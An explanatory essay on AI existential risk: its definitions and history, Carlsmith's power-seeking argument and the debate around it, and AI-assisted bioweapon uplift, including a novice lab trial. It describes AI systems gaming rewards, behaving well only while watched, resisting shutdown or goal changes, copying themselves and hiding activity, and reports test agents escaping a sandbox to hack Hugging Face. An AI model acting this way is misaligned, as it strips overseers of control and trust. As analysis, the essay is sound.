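# Could advanced AI do immense harm to humanity, and should that possibility change what people do?

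## What the claim is, and the terms it needs

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that AI systems could cause human extinction or some other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Most people who worry about it have in mind systems more capable than today's. They use "advanced AI" to mean systems that match or exceed skilled people across most intellectual work and can act over long periods without supervision. "Superintelligence" means AI that far exceeds the best people at nearly every intellectual task. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best-known companies trying to build such systems, and the heads of all three have signed a public warning about extinction from AI.

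Public debate tends to mix up three questions: whether advanced AI could cause immense harm, how likely that is, and what anyone should do about it. A person can answer them in almost any combination. Someone may think an AI takeover is possible in principle, put the chance at one in ten thousand, and still want governments to spend money on preventing it because so much is at stake. Someone else may put the chance at one in five but oppose a halt to research because they think it would let a less careful country take the lead. Evidence that helps answer one question may also be of little use for the others. If an AI system breaks into a computer network, that is evidence about what such systems can do, but it is weak evidence about the probability of extinction and, by itself, no evidence about whether a ban would work.

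### What would count as a catastrophe

A catastrophe is harm to a large share of humanity from which recovery may still be possible. Suppose terrorists used AI to design a pathogen that killed two billion people. It would be the worst event in recorded history, but about six billion people would survive, including engineers, and they could rebuild with the farms and libraries that remained.

Extinction requires much more. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026), a conceptual preprint from October, uses the word in its strict biological sense, meaning that no living member of *Homo sapiens* remains. The imagined pathogen would have to reach island villages, polar stations and submarine crews, or something else would have to kill whoever it missed. People live far apart and depend on modern infrastructure to very different degrees, so a process that wrecked the world's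 institutions or killed billions would still need some additional mechanism to eliminate everyone.

Permanent disempowerment may involve no deaths. Ministries, banks and armies might hand one decision after another to AI systems because the systems decide faster and better. Each handover would be reasonable, but eventually no election, court or engineer could change what the systems do, and people would have no realistic way to regain control. They might be healthy and rich but have no say over the world's direction. Delegation alone is not disempowerment, since people often delegate authority and take it back when they want it.

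An existential catastrophe is either extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Disempowerment of this lasting kind is one example, and Sienicki and Sienicki add another, a collapse of civilisation from which the survivors can never recover. Permanence is hard to establish, because nobody living through a collapse could observe that it was irreversible, and a failure to recover by a particular date would not prove it. A claim of permanence therefore needs its own argument for why recovery would remain impossible, in addition to evidence that something terrible could happen.

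### Deliberate, accidental and structural harm

These outcomes could happen in different ways, usually classified by human intent. Harm is deliberate if someone intends it and uses AI to cause it, and accidental if no one intends it. Structural harm results from competition and incentives, without a malicious user or a malfunctioning system.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, divided the risks in much the same way, into misuse, accident and structure. A person who turns a self-navigating drone into a mobile bomb does deliberate harm. A self-driving car that crashes because it misread its surroundings does accidental harm. Their example of structural harm was nuclear deterrence, which depends on each state being able to strike back after an attack. Better AI for processing surveillance data might let one state track another's missile submarines. The second state,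 fearing for its ability to retaliate, would then have reason to escalate first in a crisis. This could happen even if the software worked as its makers intended and nobody abused it. The war itself might involve no AI.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe also distinguished the cases by asking whose behaviour would have to change. With misuse it is a malicious individual's, and with an accident it may be a careless engineer's. In a structural case, the danger stays about the same even if any one person or firm behaves better, because the others still face the same pressure.

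When harms are sorted by human intention, harm that no person wanted counts as accidental, even if the AI system that caused it seemed to act on purpose. An example would be a system that cut off a city's power because doing so served its goal. The usual explanation for such a case is misalignment, a difference between what an AI system pursues and what its developers wanted it to pursue. Loss of control is a state in which people can no longer correct, stop or replace AI systems that affect them. Misalignment can exist without loss of control, as when engineers notice the fault and switch the system off.

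Official documents use similar categories but include a wider range of harms in them. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a large international review of the evidence, distinguish malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, in its summary *International AI safety report 2026*, gives cyberattacks, misleading information and effects on the labour market as examples. Most of these harms are far from catastrophic, so a person can accept that all three kinds of risk are real without accepting any claim about extinction.

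### Credence and expected loss

A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a probability. Suppose a homeowner's house would cost 400,000 dollars to rebuild, and her credence that it will burn down this year is 1 in 500. Her expected loss is the size of the loss multiplied by its probability, or 800 dollars a year, although she will actually lose either nothing or the house. An insurer has to charge more than 800 dollars to stay in business, say 1,000, and she pays it because losing the house would ruin her and losing 1,000 dollars would not. Expected loss is therefore the starting point for a sensible decision, but her aversion to ruin justifies paying more than that to avoid the risk.

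Insurance pays for a fire afterwards. Prevention works differently, and for AI it is the more relevant case, since nobody can compensate an extinct species. Suppose that new wiring would cost our homeowner the equivalent of 300 dollars a year and would halve the chance of fire. At a credence of 1 in 500 it saves her 400 dollars a year in expected loss, so it is worth having. The lowest probability at which a precaution is worth its cost is its action threshold. On expected loss alone the threshold is

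p* = c / (r × L),

where c is the cost of the precaution, r the share of the risk that it removes and L the size of the loss. For the wiring this gives 300 / (0.5 × 400,000), or 1.5 in 1,000. A cheap precaution against a vast loss can have a very low threshold. An expensive precaution that may not work has a high one, and so two people with the same credence can reasonably favour one measure and reject another.

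The comparison fails because insurers estimate probabilities from records of a great many houses, and nobody has records of civilisations that built superintelligence. Theorists use the term "deep uncertainty" for situations where people cannot agree on the probabilities, or even on the list of possible outcomes. Whether calculations of this kind still help under deep uncertainty is disputed.

People do state numbers all the same. "p(doom)" is the informal name for a person's credence that AI will cause an existential catastrophe, and the definitions and time spans behind it vary a good deal. Some arithmetic shows why that matters. Sienicki and Sienicki split the probability of an existential outcome into two branches, one that passes through a catastrophe and one that does not:

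P(existential) = P(catastrophe) × P(no recovery, given catastrophe) + P(existential without catastrophe).

They attach no estimates to it, so the figures that follow are invented. Suppose someone puts the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at 10% and thinks one such catastrophe in twenty would be permanent. The first branch then contributes 0.5%. If she also puts the chance of a gradual loss of human influence, with no disaster along the way, at 2%, her total is 2.5%. Two colleagues could share all her beliefs about the future and still report different numbers. One who counts only extinction would report a smaller number, and one who uses "doom" for any catastrophe would report at least 10%. Anyone who leaves out the second branch implicitly assumes that a gradual loss of influence cannot happen.

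### Where the idea came from

The novelist Samuel Butler predicted in 1863 that machines would one day hold supremacy over the world, and Alan Turing wrote in 1951 that we should expect them at some stage to take control. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician who wrote *Cybernetics*, put the worry in terms that engineers could use. He started from checkers programs that adjusted their strategy based on the record of past games. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, they could beat the people who had programmed them.

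Wiener worried about the speed of machines as much as their cleverness. A machine may finish its task long before anyone understands how it did so, and criticism then comes too late. He imagined a bottle factory programmed to maximize productivity, whose owner goes bankrupt on unsalable stock before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier. He also imagined a learning machine that trains on war games in order to control real weapons. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may win on points but destroy the country. Wiener concluded that if we cannot interrupt a machine in time, we had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". A mismatch between the two purposes is now called misalignment.

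The other half of the argument comes from the statistician I. J. Good, who defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. The result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. Researchers today use the term recursive self-improvement for AI systems doing the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then do that research faster. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966) opens with the assertion that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Good added that it would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control.

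The philosopher Nick Bostrom joined the two lines of thought in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He argued that an AI system expert at certain key software engineering tasks might improve its own algorithms until it outclassed people in every field. If its goals then conflicted with ours, it could outmanoeuvre us, and it might hide its intentions until nobody could stop it. Bostrom also thought a superintelligence might reduce the danger from other technologies, such as synthetic biology. Within a year or so of the book's publication, Stephen Hawking, Bill Gates and Elon Musk were voicing similar concerns.

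On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* to make it easier for experts to speak openly about the most severe risks. The signatories declared that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whom the Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) describes as the two most cited computer scientists, and the chief executives Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Professors from Chinese universities and specialists in pandemics, climate and nuclear technology were also among the signatories, but not Meta's leaders. The sentence contains no probability, date, mechanism or policy, which is surely part of why people who disagree about all four could sign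 it. It is good evidence that many experts take the possibility of extinction seriously, but very thin evidence about how likely it is or what to do about it.

### Present systems and present opinion

The signatories had future systems in mind, and three years later existing systems are closer to what they described. Developers in 2026 concentrate on AI agents, systems that plan, reason and use software tools to complete tasks in the real world. In February Bengio and colleagues judged that agents could carry out a variety of software engineering tasks with limited human oversight. According to the legal blog Inside Privacy in *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, they also judged that agents could not yet manage the range of complex tasks and long-term planning needed to automate many jobs fully. The field moves quickly, so that judgement,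 now eight months old, probably understates what agents can do. By July, agents that OpenAI was testing in an isolated environment had found unexpected ways to communicate with one another, reached the internet and broken into the AI company Hugging Face. But Sienicki and Sienicki, writing in October, warn that a strong result on a reasoning test does not show that a system can plan or act reliably, and that many scenarios of catastrophe still rest on capabilities that no system has demonstrated.

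People hold a range of views on these questions. Some want development to stop short of superintelligence. In October 2025, hundreds of public figures, including Nobel laureates, called for a prohibition on developing it until scientists broadly agree that this can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. The heads of the leading laboratories signed the 2023 statement and have continued to build AI. In September 2026, Anthropic acknowledged in its share prospectus that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". That same month, one of its researchers, Jacob Coxon, resigned and publicly criticised its approach. Evan Hubinger, who leads safety research at Anthropic, considers the risk from existing models low but the risk from their successors grave.

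Others reject an earlier step in the reasoning. Yann LeCun, a well-known computer scientist, holds that superintelligent machines would have no drive to preserve themselves unless someone programmed it in. Timnit Gebru, a researcher and critic of the large AI companies, objects to the attention given to hypothetical AI agency, particularly by people who have invested billions in those companies. Critics at Human Rights Watch want scientists to work on the harms AI already does. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who signed the 2023 statement, thinks the danger could arrive in one decisive event but may also build up gradually, as many connected disruptions wear down a society's resilience. Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies existential risk, sees the danger as a reason to proceed "with due caution", not to abandon AI. Max More, another philosopher, calls AI an "existential opportunity" and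 thinks the losses from not developing it should be weighed too.

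## Accidental harm: the argument that AI systems could escape human control

The accident that worries researchers most would begin with a company that wants an AI system to run a factory or a research programme. The company builds a system that plans better than its staff do, and trains it by rewarding good results. Training shapes the system's behaviour without revealing what the system is aiming at, so the company cannot be sure that the system has the aim it intended. Whatever the aim is, money, computing power and continued operation will probably help the system achieve it. A sufficiently capable system might secure all three, and people might then be unable to shut it down or take back what it had acquired.

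Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) is one of the most careful statements of this argument. Carlsmith was then an analyst at Open Philanthropy, which funds work on AI safety. He broke the argument into premises, explained what might make each one false, and assigned probabilities, so that readers who disagree with him can see where.

### Systems that plan

Carlsmith's argument concerns systems with three properties. They outperform the best people at some tasks that bring power in today's world, such as scientific research, hacking, military strategy or persuasion. They make plans in pursuit of objectives and carry them out. And they plan using models of the world that are accurate enough to represent what they could gain by acquiring power over people and things. A chess engine plans its moves very well, but its model of the board doesn't include the company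 that owns it or the switch that turns it off, so it can't plan around either.

A company could avoid much of the danger by building only narrow tools, or systems whose goals extend only a few minutes ahead. A system with such short-term goals has little to gain from a deception that would benefit it next year. But people have long-term projects, and Carlsmith expects competition to lead them to automate more and more of that work. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, lists gaps in the argument but first gives the usual reasons for expecting goal-directed systems, which are that they are likely to be valuable and that training may produce them even if nobody intends it. Carlsmith gives a one-in-five chance that the incentives to build such systems will turn out weak, mostly because collections of specialised systems might do the work without any of them planning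 strategically.

### What training controls

Programmers write ordinary software line by line, and they can look up the line that caused an error. Developers train modern AI systems instead. They start with a network containing billions of adjustable numbers, have it attempt tasks, score the attempts, and use an automatic procedure to change the numbers to raise the score. After enough rounds, the system does well. The developers then know how it behaved in training, but they cannot look up what it is trying to do in its code.

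An AI system can go wrong because its objective is badly specified. When developers cannot measure what they want, they reward something that usually goes with it. Carlsmith describes a system that was supposed to complete a boat race but was rewarded for hitting green blocks along the course. It learned to drive in circles, hitting the same blocks repeatedly. Another system, trained with human feedback to grasp an object, learned to move its hand so that it looked to the human as if it were grasping the object. Engineers can generally fix such faults in weak systems. The faults are harder to foresee in stronger systems, because these systems are valuable for finding solutions nobody thought of, and some of those solutions will earn a high score without doing what anyone wanted.

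A system can also learn the wrong goal when the score measures exactly what its developers want. Suppose developers train a system to reach the exit of a maze, and a green arrow marks the exit in every training maze. A system that seeks exits and one that seeks green arrows get the same scores, so training does not favour one over the other. If the arrow is somewhere else in a new maze, the second system will go to the arrow instead of the exit. Carlsmith takes this example from Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger and adds human evolution, the example people most often use to make this argument. Natural selection favoured ancestors who passed on their genes, but it produced people who care about sex, status and avoiding injury, and who use birth control. Carlsmith also cites a secondhand account of a simulation by Ackley and Littman in which trees hid agents from predators. The agents evolved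 such a strong attraction to trees that, once past reproductive age, they would starve rather than leave them.

A more intelligent system would better understand what its developers meant, but it might not pursue it. If developers reward a system with bananas for behaving well, it may learn exactly what they count as good behaviour and do it to get the bananas. Good behaviour in training is therefore hard to interpret. A system with almost any long-term goal would have a reason to score well if scoring well led to its release. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), a survey organised around claims close to Carlsmith's, includes as a precondition that some systems will know that they are AI systems and whether they are in training or in use. Such a system could behave well only while people were checking.

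Carlsmith considers it an open empirical question how often the goals AI systems learn will differ from the ones their developers intended. The systems that score best may be those that share their developers' aims. Developers can also search for inputs that expose bad goals, and they may learn to identify a system's objectives from its internal workings.

### Why different goals call for the same means

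Nick Bostrom argued in a 2012 paper, and again in *Superintelligence*, that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. He called this the orthogonality thesis. If he is right, a system intelligent enough to be dangerous would not necessarily see that its goal was foolish. Carlsmith illustrates the thesis with a program built to lose at chess. If its makers increase its intelligence, it will lose more skilfully, but it will not come to see the merit of winning or of relieving poverty, even after it has learned what people mean by "good".

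The orthogonality thesis concerns only what is possible. Intelligence and goals might still be strongly correlated in practice, a point Carlsmith credits to the philosopher David Chalmers. The thesis therefore removes one reason for comfort, but the case that dangerous goals are likely has to rest on how training works.

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different goals have reason to seek the same means. Stephen Omohundro, a computer scientist, argued for it in 2008, and Bostrom listed such means. An agent has a reason to preserve itself, because it can keep pursuing its goal only if it continues to exist. It also has a reason to resist having its goal changed, because it would then stop working towards the present one. Greater intelligence, better technology and more resources help with almost any goal. Carlsmith suggests thinking of power as the number of options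 an agent has. With more options, an agent is more likely to have one that leads to an outcome it ranks highly.

OpenAI produced a small example when it trained two teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated space containing blocks and ramps. It rewarded the hiders for staying out of sight and the seekers for seeing them, but rewarded neither team for handling the objects. The hiders learned to shut the seekers out with blocks, and the seekers learned to use a ramp to get in. The hiders then learned to take the ramp first and lock it inside their room. Controlling the objects helped both teams, so both learned to do it. This is limited evidence about advanced systems, though, because the agents' world was very simple, nobody knows how much they planned, and OpenAI was not trying to discourage them from taking control of things.

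An AI system can also misbehave without seeking power. Carlsmith imagines one that manages an electrical grid and, because of a fault in its objectives, supplies only one of two towns during certain storms. People might die, but humanity's future would be safe. The danger would be much greater if the system broke into other computers to improve its calculations, or resisted engineers who tried to remove its influence over the grid. Carlsmith predicts that misaligned goals would lead to power-seeking, but he treats this as an empirical claim that could turn out false. Training might produce systems that never consider plans for gaining power, even when those plans would work. He would not want to rely on this, because such a system would have to understand the world well enough to see the advantages of power and yet ignore them every time. Thorstad, in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*,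 disputes the mathematical results that some researchers have used to support that prediction.

How much power people seek depends on how much effort it would take, and on laws, rivals and scruples. This helps explain why most people, who also make plans, do not try to take over the world. Carlsmith notes that few people devote their lives to founding a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. A system far more capable than the people around it might gain power easily, and any scruples it had would come from its training.

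In this argument, the system would harm people because they threatened its objectives or competed with it for resources. It need not hate them, just as someone who drains a marsh to build houses need not hate the frogs that die there. Sienicki and Sienicki think that words such as "ambition" and "resentment" distract from better questions: what objectives a system pursues, what it can do, and whether anyone can intervene in time.

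The argument also doesn't assume that AI systems are conscious. A plan to copy a program onto other computers works equally well whether or not the program feels anything. Consciousness matters for other reasons. Carlsmith thinks that some AI systems may be owed moral consideration, in which case people could wrong these systems by the way they train and use them. Whether AI systems are conscious might also affect how bad a future under their control would be.

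### Whether people could stop it

A system that seeks power does little harm while people can still switch it off. To stop them from doing so, it might make copies of itself, obtain money and computing power, hide what it was doing, or make itself so useful that nobody wanted to do without it. According to Carlsmith, it would have some advantages in open conflict. Biological weapons would not affect it, it could restore itself from backups, and it might have no fixed location to retaliate against. People would also have advantages, since they built the world's infrastructure for their own use.

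Carlsmith does not think the system is certain to succeed. He can imagine a series of increasingly severe failures in which AI systems steal money or seize infrastructure, and people contain each failure. Governments and companies would react with recalls, laws and treaties. Nuclear accidents led countries such as the United States to use much less nuclear power, perhaps less than was good for them, and governments and scientists have held back from human cloning. But if a safe method is more expensive or reduces performance, careful developers are at a disadvantage against careless ones. A misaligned system might also behave well for years after its release, until some other disruption made an open attempt to take power worth the risk.

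Recursive self-improvement would make all of this harder. People would have less time between the first alarming failure and a system they could not correct. Sienicki and Sienicki express the problem as a gap,

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t),

where C_AI is what AI systems can do at time t and C_control is the combined capacity of developers, governments and other institutions to understand, monitor and interrupt them. The gap widens whenever C_AI grows faster than C_control. Automated research raises the growth of C_AI directly. It helps with control only if people also put AI systems to work on oversight and can trust the results. Neither quantity has an agreed unit, as Sienicki and Sienicki admit, and a widening gap may still leave an adequate margin of safety.

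Faster progress also makes the same lead in time a larger lead in capability. Suppose one developer is six months ahead of its nearest rival. Its best system would be about 1.4 times as capable as the rival's if capability doubles every year, but 64 times as capable if it doubles every month. In the second case, there may be no other system able to keep it in check. Carlsmith makes this point without numbers, and the figures here are invented. He also notes that a system with sound objectives could build a successor with unsound ones, but sets that problem aside. He considers it a very open question whether development will ever accelerate like this.

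### Six premises and a number

Carlsmith applied his six premises to the period up to 2070. Each probability after the first assumes that all the earlier premises are true.

| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build capable, planning, strategically aware systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
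| 3. It is much harder to build ones that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power in this way, together causing more than 1 trillion dollars of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. Their power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. This disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

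The product, 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, is about 5%.

He doubts premises 3 and 5 most. He thinks it would be very difficult to build a system that would never seek power. But developers need only a system that doesn't seek power in the circumstances it actually meets, and selecting strongly against visible power-seeking in training may help a lot. Developers who can see that a system is dangerous also have good reasons not to release it, including the risk of lawsuits and their own safety. The premise is therefore most likely true if dangerous systems hide their faults well, or if they are so profitable that somebody releases them anyway.

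Premise 5 concerns what happens after AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage, roughly as much as six Hurricane Katrinas. Carlsmith gives people a 60% chance of keeping or regaining control even then. By an estimate he cites, Covid-19 cost the United States about $16 trillion, and people remained in control of the country.

Carlsmith asks readers to put very little weight on the numbers. Low and high guesses for the premises gave results ranging from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate varied between 1% and 10%, depending partly on his mood. He would add a percentage point or two for power-seeking catastrophes that do not fit all six premises. He also worried that such specific accounts of the future are usually wrong, and that most of the people he discussed the subject with were already concerned about it.

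In May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10%. He moved to Anthropic in November 2025 to help design the character of its Claude models. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he wrote that the technology such companies are building has a "double-digit" probability of destroying humanity's entire future. This later estimate has no end date and covers more than power-seeking, so it does not show how far his original estimate has changed since 2022.

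### Whether multiplying makes the answer too small

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination. He gave Trump at best a 50% chance at each and arrived at about 2%. By late March Trump had passed four of the six. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets put it at 75%. *Multiple stage fallacy*, an online article, uses the case to explain how a forecaster can make almost any event look very unlikely, even one that happened, by dividing it into enough stages and giving each a moderate probability. Eliezer Yudkowsky has warned against this error. He founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest organisations concerned with the dangers of AI.

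Kaufman's *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) quotes Yudkowsky's main diagnosis of the fallacy. Forecasters must multiply conditional probabilities, so for each stage they must imagine that all the earlier stages have happened and ask what they would then believe. For example, a candidate who has survived four rounds is probably stronger than anyone thought at the start.

Nate Soares, MIRI's president, made the same criticism of Carlsmith in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. He argued that people trying to sound reasonably uncertain will give each step a probability of around 50%, which multiplies out to about 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's estimate of 5% lies between these, and Soares suspected that the multi-step format had produced it.

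Carlsmith had anticipated the complaint. His probabilities were conditional, and in an appendix he reduced the argument to three premises with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which again gives about 5%. The agreement is weak reassurance, because he had tried to make the two versions match. His better reply is that some claims do depend on many conditions. In his exchange with Soares, he gave the example of a man who wins the lottery and shortly afterwards, on New Year's Day, is struck by lightning while a shark eats him. Multiplying is the right way to estimate that probability. Doing it well requires working out how many separate conditions an argument has, and stating any common cause behind them as its own premise.

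*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* points out that counting routes to disaster instead of obstacles can make the estimate too high. Ten independent routes with a 10% chance each give a total chance of 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Soares's objection is therefore a good reason to re-examine Carlsmith's later premises, but it doesn't show what probabilities they should have. Carlsmith did tell Soares that he had been thinking about revising premise 5, because AI systems that do a trillion dollars of damage may tend to go on to take over.

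The argument's format explains little of the difference between the two men's estimates. Soares gave the three premises 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. His estimate from the six-premise version was not much lower, at 69%. Using his 85% for the first premise in Carlsmith's shorter calculation raises the result only from 4.6% to 6%. Nearly all of the gap comes from the other two premises, on how hard it is to build a safe system and whether people could recover from a failure.

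### Yudkowsky and Soares: catastrophe as the default

Yudkowsky and Soares made their case to the general public in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* summarises their claim that life on Earth will end if OpenAI or any other company builds AI that is smarter than people at everything.

Clara Collier's *More Was Possible* (2025) describes the argument that MIRI has developed since the 2000s. In this argument, an intelligence explosion of the kind I. J. Good described continues until a single agent exceeds all of humanity in every mental ability. The process distorts beyond recognition whatever values its makers tried to give the agent. The agent ends up with alien purposes, and keeping people alive is not the most efficient way to fulfil them.

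"Default" means what happens unless something specific prevents it. In the book, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence with strange goals would have no reason to arrange for people to flourish, just as people building a house don't care whether it contains a prime number of stones. They consider reasons it might spare us, for example that we could be useful to it, trade with it or make good pets, and reject them all.

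Soares had explained in his comments that he expects such a system to win because he thinks high-quality thinking is the scarce part of decisive power. Much of the rest is available over the internet, where anyone can obtain money anonymously and hire people to do laboratory work without meeting them. A system that understood proteins well enough might design microscopic machines that spread undetected into every human body and then killed everyone at once. Carlsmith replied that without nanotechnology, engineered biology or almost unlimited hacking ability, it is harder to describe how a sudden takeover would happen. He also doubted that such abilities would arrive all at once, comparing them to the first aeroplanes, which flew only a few hundred feet and took years to improve.

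Soares claims that engineers will not solve alignment between the arrival of the first sufficiently capable system and the time somebody deploys one, though he does not claim that it is harder than any problem they have ever faced. He compares saying "maybe it won't be very hard" to a programmer saying "maybe my code won't have bugs". Carlsmith expects developers to have years of work with systems capable enough for them to learn something about the real problem. He also gives less weight to the example of evolution because developers, unlike natural selection, will be watching for unintended goals.

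Soares and Carlsmith also disagree about how people would respond to a frightening accident. Soares called the coronavirus a ten-trillion-dollar warning about pandemics and predicted that governments would not even ban research that makes viruses more dangerous. He also doubted that AI would provide many useful warnings, because a system able to do a trillion dollars of damage is probably close to being able to kill everyone. Carlsmith found the virus example fairly compelling but pointed to the reaction after Three Mile Island and Chernobyl as a counterexample. If an AI system killed 50 million people before anyone got it under control, he could readily imagine research bans and countries threatening to bomb one another's computing centres.

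Much of the criticism has come from people who share the worry. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* contrasts MIRI with "incrementalists", who favour a more moderate and cautious approach. Collier, who also takes the danger of superintelligent AI seriously, thinks the book depends on a premise it barely mentions, that AI will jump quickly from below human ability to far above it. Yudkowsky and Soares write that "humanity only gets one shot at the real test". But if progress is continuous, even if fairly fast, people can study each generation of systems and learn from its failures before the next one arrives. Yudkowsky has replied that his arguments do not depend on a sudden jump.

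He is right about part of the argument. Training can produce the wrong goals whether progress is fast or slow. Even under gradual progress, there must be a first occasion on which a system could take control if it tried, and no earlier test will have reproduced it exactly. But gradual progress would allow many tests that came close, and the book's near-certainty is justified only if developers would learn too little from all of them. Collier's objection seriously weakens the case for that near-certainty, but it has much less effect on Carlsmith's argument, which already includes a good chance that people notice failures and correct them.

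Collier also questions how Yudkowsky and Soares use present systems as evidence. They argue that AI will have alien values because developers grow it through training instead of designing it by hand. But Yudkowsky had reached the same conclusion in 2006, when he expected programmers to write such systems by hand. Today's systems also learn from human writing, which may make their values less strange. When chatbots have flattered users into dependency, they have done so for a familiar reason, because flattery keeps people using the product. Collier added in September 2025 that overtly hostile behaviour had become vanishingly rare in ChatGPT. But ten months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and a system that behaved well only while people were watching would also rarely show overt hostility.

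*Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, a harsher critique in the libertarian magazine Reason, objects that Yudkowsky and Soares offer thought experiments where they need extraordinary evidence, and that they build their conclusion into their definition of intelligence. The first objection is fair, because their book claims near-certainty about machines nobody has built. The second does not apply to Carlsmith, who defines a system's abilities separately from its goals and treats the link between planning and power-seeking as a prediction that experience could refute.

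## Deliberate harm: people who use AI to kill or to seize power

An AI system that does exactly what its user asks can still help cause a catastrophe if the user wants one. Carlsmith's argument depends on a system that plans, has learned the wrong goal and can outwit the people around it. Much less capable systems could be used for deliberate harm, which requires only a useful tool and a person with a motive. Most of the dispute is about how many people have such a motive and how much of the work a tool can do for them.

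### Skill, time and accomplices

Someone who wants to kill many people usually lacks the means. They would need years of training and a lot of equipment, or accomplices, any of whom might lose their nerve or go to the police. David Manheim, who founded the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience, says in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* that people should first ask why there is so little terrorism. His answer is that most people don't want to commit it. The few who do are seldom the ones who could build a biological weapon.

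Dario Amodei of Anthropic fears that AI will bring the motive and the ability together. In an essay that Transformer quotes, he writes that renting a powerful AI "gives intelligence to malicious (but otherwise average) people", and that sooner or later one of them would use it to kill millions. Researchers use the word "uplift" for the improvement in what a person can do with AI, compared with what the same person could do with the internet alone. A simple product shows why uplift might matter so much:

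N = M × s × q,

where N is the expected number of successful attacks in a year, M the number of people who want to commit mass murder, s the share of them who can mount a serious attempt, and q the chance that an attempt succeeds. Suppose, with invented figures, that M is 1,000, s is 1 in 10,000 and q is 1 in 10. The world should then expect one such attack in a century. If AI raises s to 1 in 100, it should expect one a year, although nobody has become more murderous. The rarity of past attacks is some comfort, but it is a fact about N. It would look the same whether few people wanted to do this or many wanted to and couldn't, and AI makes a large difference only in the latter case.

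The sceptical reply concerns q. Olvera, in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, points out that a biological attack requires many steps to succeed in sequence, and that seven steps with a 50% chance each give less than a 1% chance overall. She argues that AI helps a lot with research and planning, but that most of the remaining steps are manual and depend on experience. Raising three of her seven steps to 90% would lift the total to only about 4.6%. But a patient attacker can try again. With three independent attempts at each step, the chance per step rises from 50% to 87.5%, and the overall chance rises to about 39%. Retrying works only if he can tell what went wrong, can afford more materials and attracts no attention. Much therefore depends on whether AI can help a beginner recognise and correct his mistakes in the lab.

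### The trial with 153 novices

The best evidence on this comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), a study by Active Site, a non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The researchers recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly gave 77 of them access to AI models as well as the internet. The other 76 had only the internet. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on tasks that resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, using harmless material. They received objectives but no instructions, and had to pick the right supplies from a list that included useless ones. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters that block dangerous biology questions switched off.

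Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the internet group. This surprised almost all of the 77 forecasters and specialists whom Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked to predict the result in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. Their median guesses were 27% with AI and 12% without. Virologists were furthest off, at 40% and 30%.

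With only nine successes in total, though, the trial had too few to distinguish a modest benefit from none. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data fit anything from a large hindrance to more than a doubling. Hong and colleagues calculated that, given how few people succeeded without AI, they had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Other measures leaned in AI's favour. In growing human cells, the task where most people succeeded, 68.8% of the AI group managed it, compared with 55.3% of the group without AI, and the AI group took about six fewer days. After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers also built a statistical model that pooled all the tasks. It estimated a 1.4-fold benefit for a typical task, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is therefore decent evidence against a very large benefit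 to novices from the models of mid-2025, but it doesn't rule out a smaller one.

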